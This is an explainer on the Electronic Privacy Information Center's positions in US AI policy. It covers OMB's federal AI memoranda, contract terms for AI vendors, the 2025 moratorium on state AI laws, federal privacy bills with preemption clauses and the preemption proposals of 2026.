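M-24-10 does not cover AI that is a component of a national security system, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from its risk-management practices. EPIC worried that a system with mostly civilian uses could be exempt from the rules because an intelligence agency also used it.

EPIC's main example was the State Department's Consular Consolidated Database, which supports decisions on visas and passports and connects to facial recognition software. According to a 2016 news report that EPIC cited, the database held more than 290 million passport-related records and 184 million visa records. Intelligence agencies also have access to it. EPIC wanted the exemption to depend on how the database was being used, so the rules would apply when consular staff ran a face search but not when the National Security Agency did. Agencies would also have to justify each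 exemption to OMB.

OMB refused to change the exemptions. It cited the executive order, which reserved national security systems for a separate memorandum, and said that agencies do not classify systems as national security systems lightly. This reasoning answers commenters who wanted the exemptions removed better than it answers EPIC, which had asked OMB to interpret the exemption narrowly and to say explicitly that systems with both national security and other uses were covered.

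EPIC nevertheless welcomed the final memorandum. In *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024), it said the memorandum went further than most American AI regulation and advanced practices EPIC had championed. Most of those practices were already in the draft, so the December comment cannot be the reason they were included. EPIC still wanted closer oversight of waivers and national security uses, and a definition that covered more than systems that are the "principal basis" for a decision.

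### What EPIC wanted in government contracts

Agencies buy much of their AI from companies, and a contract can prevent an agency from inspecting what it has bought. EPIC had reviewed 621 AI contracts for a report on state procurement. In its comment to OMB, it said that few had strong data protections and only a few required audits. It asked OMB for sample contract language on three matters:

- **Data:** the agency should control its data and what the vendor produces from it. EPIC cited an Illinois contract that gave the state sole ownership of the vendor's work.
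- **Inspection:** vendors should report on their systems and allow independent audits. A Michigan contract required the vendor to deposit its source code with a third party, which could check it against the working software.
- **Exit:** contracts should expire on set terms and let the agency take over the system. EPIC found no existing clause that did this.

OMB did not require particular contract terms in M-24-10 and left procurement to a later memorandum. When it asked for views on procurement, EPIC and five other groups, including the Brennan Center for Justice and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, replied with *Comments Regarding the Office of Management and Budget's Request for Information* (2024), dated 29 April.

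The groups wanted agencies, before asking for bids, to compare buying a system with building it themselves or using no AI. Vendors would then have to provide the information needed for an impact assessment and an independent audit, including their own test results and the limitations of their data. Vendors that reached contract negotiations should expect to give deeper access, for example by placing source code and model weights with a third party. Vendors would also publish this information, except what they strictly needed to withhold to protect legitimate trade secrets.

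EPIC and the Brennan Center for Justice also proposed a way for agencies to impose these duties on AI vendors under existing procurement rules. Contracting officers may set "special standards of responsibility" that a company must meet before it can win certain kinds of contract. The Federal Transit Administration already sets such standards for bus manufacturers, which must have special testing and manufacturing controls.

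As a test case, the groups chose software that scans social media for threats. A vendor would have to disclose how often the software wrongly classified posts as hostile and whether it could recognise sarcasm. The groups thought existing monitoring programmes had such a poor record that agencies should stop buying these tools altogether.

### The 2025 replacements

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. That April, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) replaced M-24-10. In it, OMB promised to promote American AI while "maintaining strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy".

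M-25-21 kept much of the earlier structure. Agencies still have chief AI officers, publish annual AI inventories, and assess, test and monitor their riskier systems. The memo merges the rights and safety categories into "high-impact AI" and gives agencies a year to apply the required practices to it. The new category still covers only systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision, a limit EPIC had wanted OMB to loosen.

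The new memorandum dropped the right to opt out of AI and deal with a human instead, along with the separate duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. People affected by a high-impact system should still have access to human review and a chance to appeal. A benefits applicant can therefore challenge a decision afterwards, but no longer has a general right under the memorandum to keep AI out of it.

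A companion memorandum on procurement, M-25-22, kept a data protection close to what EPIC had requested. It requires contracts to bar vendors from using an agency's non-public data to train commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent. In M-24-10, a similar safeguard was only something for agencies to consider.

### Do the rules slow useful adoption?

Officials in both administrations wanted agencies to use more AI. In 2024 OMB called promoting innovation a "core objective" of its memorandum and refused to make agencies wait for further safeguards before adopting AI. In its 2025 memorandum, OMB told agencies they are "empowered to drive AI innovation".

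Commenters on the 2023 draft had more specific complaints. Some said notices to affected people would overburden agencies. Others said vendors could not fully document the enormous datasets behind some models, or that public inventories might help attackers. Many thought agencies could not meet the original August 2024 deadline, which OMB extended by four months.

EPIC accepts that compliance takes time, trained staff and money, and it asked OMB to make sure agencies funded it. EPIC argued in its comment that better oversight must come before better models, because a bad system can cost more than a delay. Michigan, for example, abandoned a $47 million unemployment system after litigation revealed thousands of false fraud allegations, then paid Deloitte $59 million for a replacement.

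The Michigan case is a good argument for testing systems that can accuse people of fraud. It is a weaker argument for assessing low-risk tools, such as software that summarises news articles for staff, which EPIC's basic assessment would also cover. EPIC did not estimate what the basic assessments would cost across the government, or what the public loses when an agency is slow to adopt a tool that would shorten waiting times.

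Part of EPIC's case is also out of date, because in 2023 it cited the errors of GPT-4 and DALL-E 2, and current models are far more capable. But an applicant rejected using a more accurate model can still get no explanation, and EPIC's requests for notice, reasons and appeals do not depend on how often the software is wrong.

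## Why has EPIC opposed a federal ban on state AI laws?

EPIC opposed the ban because it would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws without giving people any federal protection. House Republicans proposed it in May 2025 as a ten-year moratorium, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill on 1 July. The White House and members of Congress have since tried several other ways to override state AI laws. However, EPIC supported federal privacy bills in 2022 and 2024 that would have displaced some state laws.

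### The House's ten-year bar

On 14 May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium as part of President Trump's budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any existing or new law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It had a narrow exception for criminal laws, and states could still have enforced laws that "facilitate" AI.

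The moratorium's definitions were broad enough to cover almost any computational tool, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium. EPIC wants similarly broad definitions in accountability bills, but in a ban they would have blocked more state laws.

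On 19 May EPIC signed a coalition letter to House leaders and other members of Congress, reproduced in the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The signatories called the moratorium a "total immunity provision" and said a company that deliberately designed a harmful algorithm would be unaccountable to lawmakers and the public. That overstates the case, because they also acknowledged that states would still have general laws on injury and discrimination. Their narrower argument is more convincing. A tenant rejected because of race could still rely on anti-discrimination law, but without state transparency rules, the tenant and regulators might not learn how the landlord's software reached its decision.

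EPIC (2025) announced on 21 May that it had joined the advocacy group Demand Progress and over 140 other organisations in the letter. EPIC's Alan Butler called the ten-year ban "a gift to Big Tech" and predicted that AI developers would use the time to build unproven systems, then tell Congress the systems had become too complex to regulate.

The House passed the budget bill the next day. A week later, EPIC's Kara Williams and the Consumer Federation of America's Ben Winters published a longer reply to the moratorium's supporters, *Debunking Myths About AI Laws and the Proposed Moratorium* (2025). Their main objection was that Congress was offering nothing to replace the laws it would block. Their organisations had been asking Congress for a comprehensive privacy law for over 25 years, and Williams and Winters saw no reason to expect faster action on AI.

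At a hearing on 21 May, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported the moratorium, said he wanted it to last "months, not years". Williams and Winters replied that in that case he should not support a bill that set it at ten years.

### The Senate's broadband condition

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority when most bills need 60 votes to advance. Provisions in a reconciliation bill have to concern the budget, and a moratorium on state AI laws does not obviously do so. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore linked the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, which gives states money to extend internet service.

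Cruz's first version mentioned the broadband money, but Alvarez reads it as binding every state, including those that took none. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, raised concerns, and Cruz then tied enforcement more closely to the funding. The bill added $500 million to the programme, but Alvarez argues that the revised wording probably put the whole $42.5 billion at risk. A state that wanted to enforce its AI laws might then have lost money it was already counting on for rural broadband.

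The Senate version also dropped the House's exception for criminal laws. As an example of a law the moratorium could have blocked, Alvarez cites one from Utah that extended the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

### The compromise and Tennessee's ELVIS Act

On 30 June Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, announced a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years. Blackburn had worried about the moratorium's effect on child protection laws and on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects artists' voices from misuse of AI. The compromise was meant to spare such laws unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI or "algorithmic decision systems".

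On the same day, EPIC (2025) objected that many laws against AI harms, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act, necessarily burden AI more than other technology. Suppose a company sells software that clones a singer's voice, and Tennessee tries to stop it under the Act. The company could argue that the Act burdens AI disproportionately because it is aimed at AI. Tennessee could reply that a burden is disproportionate only if it outweighs the harm the law prevents, and on that reading the Act might survive. But "undue" and "disproportionate" were joined by "or", so Tennessee would also have to show that the burden was not undue.

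EPIC said only that states "arguably" could not enforce such laws, and the moratorium's wording does not support a much stronger claim. Still, the uncertainty alone could have deterred states from enforcing them. According to Alvarez, the moratorium let private parties sue to enforce it, so a state could have faced years of litigation over each law it tried to apply.

EPIC's Caitriona Fitzgerald said the repeated rewrites showed that a sweeping ban "simply does not work". Butler reissued his May statement, changing "10-year" to "5-year".

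Blackburn soon turned against the compromise, saying it could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill. Fewer senators opposed overriding state AI laws than the margin suggests. Blackburn herself objected that Congress should first pass federal protections for children and online privacy. Alvarez, too, attributes the defeat to the provision's drafting and procedural problems, not to near-unanimous support for state regulation.

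### Patchwork, national market and China

Supporters of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, say that companies cannot reasonably follow a different set of AI rules in every state. In November 2025, President Trump called for one federal standard instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026, by Jung of TechFreedom, a technology-policy think tank).

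Williams and Winters had answered this argument in May. State lawmakers had introduced about 1,000 AI bills that year, but many only set up task forces or funded government use of AI. Colorado was the only state with a broad law on automated decisions, and other states had largely copied its approach, so companies would not need a separate compliance system for each state.

They also praised states as "laboratories of democracy" whose different approaches could teach Congress what works. These two arguments conflict. Congress learns less when states copy one another, but when states experiment, companies do face the different rules they complain about. Williams and Winters pointed out that most AI laws exempt smaller businesses, but a start-up would still have to check whether it qualified in each state. Alvarez concedes that small firms' worries about compliance costs may have some basis.

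The national-market argument is stronger, because a company usually sells the same AI system across the country and one strict state could affect what it offers everywhere. Supporters often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stopped states from taxing internet access. Alvarez replies that this law covered one clearly defined activity, while the moratorium would have affected hiring, health care, housing and elections.

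EPIC's alternative is a federal "floor", a minimum standard that states can exceed. In *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, Fitzgerald named eight federal privacy laws that work this way, including the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Video Privacy Protection Act, and said none had led to a wave of state laws. The comparison is only partly reassuring for companies, because those laws cover narrow subjects that never attracted a thousand state bills in one year.

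Supporters of a ban also argue that state rules could make the United States lose its lead over China. At the May hearing, many representatives asked how the country could win the AI race. Williams and Winters said it should aim for "responsible innovation", but that answer changes the goal and doesn't show whether state laws slow American companies down. The Colorado law was a better answer because it covered decisions in areas such as housing and health care and had little to do with how fast a laboratory could train a new model. Williams and Winters also argued that regulation can help careful companies, which otherwise lose sales to competitors that skip safety testing.

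Their answer about Colorado has since weakened, because California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most advanced models. But these laws mainly require transparency, and Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, said there was no evidence that AI companies were unable to comply with existing state laws. Few of those laws had taken effect by late 2025, so there was also little evidence of how much good they did.

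### The privacy bills EPIC supported

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) would have set national rules for companies that collect personal data. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2 in July 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022). The bill would have overridden state provisions "covered by" its own but preserved some other state laws, including certain consumer protection and civil rights laws.

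In return, the bill included federal rules on algorithms. According to EPIC's summary (2022), large data holders would have to assess their algorithms' effects and describe how they would reduce potential harms. Any company that developed an algorithm for consequential decisions would also have to evaluate its design.

That June, Fitzgerald (2022) testified in support of the bill in *Hearing on Protecting America's Consumers*. Fitzgerald said companies should have to explain how they developed each algorithm, what data they trained it on and what it was meant to do, because otherwise the assessments might become "box-checking exercises". Fitzgerald did not object to preemption in the testimony, and mentioned it only when asking Congress to let the FTC write rules to carry out that section and other parts of the bill.

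California officials objected to the 2022 bill, and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi sided with them. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* quotes her statement that states "must be allowed to address rapid changes" in technology. EPIC supported the bill at the time, but three years later it made much the same argument as Pelosi against the AI moratorium.

The American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) followed in April 2024. Its first draft required design evaluations and impact assessments, and gave people the right to be notified and to opt out when an algorithm made consequential decisions about things like housing or jobs, according to White & Case's *Proposed American Privacy Rights Act seeks to establish a comprehensive national framework*.

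In a letter to the committee that month, EPIC (2024) said it still preferred a federal floor but accepted that a national law would require compromise. It said that if APRA displaced state privacy laws, it had to be stronger than those laws and able to keep up with new technology. EPIC also proposed a waiver modeled on the Clean Air Act, which lets states seek federal permission to set stricter rules. A state could keep its privacy law by showing that it protected people more than APRA did.

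The waiver would have let strong state laws survive, but states would have depended on federal officials to grant it. California's vehicle emission rules show the risk. Alvarez notes that a federal waiver supported them only "until recently".

A later APRA draft removed the civil rights protections and algorithm audits. On 25 June, EPIC (2024) joined other groups in asking the committee to restore them or stop advancing the bill. The committee cancelled its vote two days later, and neither APRA nor ADPPA became law.

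EPIC has been fairly consistent in accepting some preemption if the federal rules are stronger than the state laws they replace. The moratorium did not meet that condition because it contained no protections. It would have paused state authority for a fixed period, while the privacy bills would have replaced certain state rules with permanent federal ones.

Butler wrote in 2025 that the privacy bills were designed to preserve state authority outside a specific federal standard, which slightly oversimplifies them. EPIC had warned in its 2024 letter that APRA's preemption compromise would be "very difficult both for businesses to follow and courts to decipher". Relying on the FTC to keep the federal rules current also looks riskier now that the agency has lost interest in regulating AI.

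Fitzgerald explained EPIC's position most clearly in her testimony on the SECURE Data Act, a privacy bill that a House subcommittee considered around the start of June 2026. She said EPIC had supported ADPPA and APRA, despite disagreeing with their preemption provisions, because their rules were largely stronger than existing state laws. The new bill, she said, was weaker than the weakest state privacy law, yet it would displace any state law "relating to" its provisions.

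That phrase is much broader than "covered by". Fitzgerald cited a Kentucky school district that had won a $27 million settlement from social media companies over designs it called addictive. Because many of the district's claims involved personalised feeds and privacy policies, companies facing similar lawsuits could argue that the claims against them "relate to" the federal law. Fitzgerald told the subcommittee that passing the bill would be worse than having no federal privacy law.

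### The defence bill and the executive order

Cruz said in September 2025 that the moratorium was "not at all dead". In November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise proposed adding a version of it to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump endorsed the idea.

On 19 November, EPIC signed another coalition letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). The letter reused most of the May text and accused the proposal's backers of trying to slip preemption into a larger bill. MLex's *US AI policy group celebrates state AI law preemption dropping* (2025) reported that Scalise said on 2 December that the defence bill would not include preemption. Republican governors and the lawmakers drafting the bill had also resisted the proposal.

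Nine days later Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. Cruz attended the signing, along with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House AI adviser David Sacks. The order did not itself override any state law. It gave federal agencies several tasks:

- The Justice Department would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would list states with "onerous" laws and try to withhold some of their broadband funding.
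- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.
- The FTC would issue a policy statement on state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".

The president's advisers would also draft a bill to preempt state AI laws. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* listed subjects that the bill had to leave to states, including child safety and state governments' purchase and use of AI.

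EPIC answered on 12 December with *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025), in which Butler called the order "exactly the opposite of what our country needs". Fitzgerald repeated that Congress could set a national standard and still let states address new risks.

Three days later, Butler questioned the order's legal basis in an article. Butler argued that the Communications Commission has authority over communications providers, not AI companies, and that no state has a law requiring changes to truthful outputs. Butler also reasoned that Cruz would not have needed legislation if the Commerce Department could already impose the condition on broadband money. Butler also expected that the Justice Department could not sue over state laws on its own and would have to join companies' lawsuits, where it would have no special power over the courts.

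The Justice Department joined a case against Colorado's AI law, which Williams and Winters had defended. According to Jung, the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. By June 2026, Colorado lawmakers had advanced a bill to replace the law with a narrower one. Butler was right about how the department would intervene but may have underestimated the effect. The timing suggests that federal involvement added pressure, though it does not prove that the state would otherwise have kept enforcing the law.

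### The 2026 proposals

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. For three years, it would also bar states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States could still regulate how companies deploy AI.

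This proposal is harder to dismiss than the moratorium because it includes federal duties. Maldonado (2026), in *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, a statement for the Center for Data Innovation, praised its transparency requirements, independent audits and single federal standard. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI, but concluded that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it preempts state laws.

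In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a coalition argued that states cannot regulate deployment without affecting development. For example, if a state bans lending algorithms that discriminate by race, a developer may have to change how it trains its model, and could then claim that the state was regulating development. The coalition feared that the cost of fighting such claims would discourage attorneys general from bringing even cases they might win. It also listed the ELVIS Act, which Blackburn had tried to protect a year earlier, among the laws at stake.

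EPIC is not listed as a signatory of the letter, but that does not mean it supports the draft. The draft seems to offer too little by the standard EPIC applied to the privacy bills. Its main duties for developers concern catastrophic risks, but it could also preempt state rules on discrimination.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on another bill, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it too would override state AI laws.

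Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December 2026. California's law on advanced AI developers has been in force since January, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
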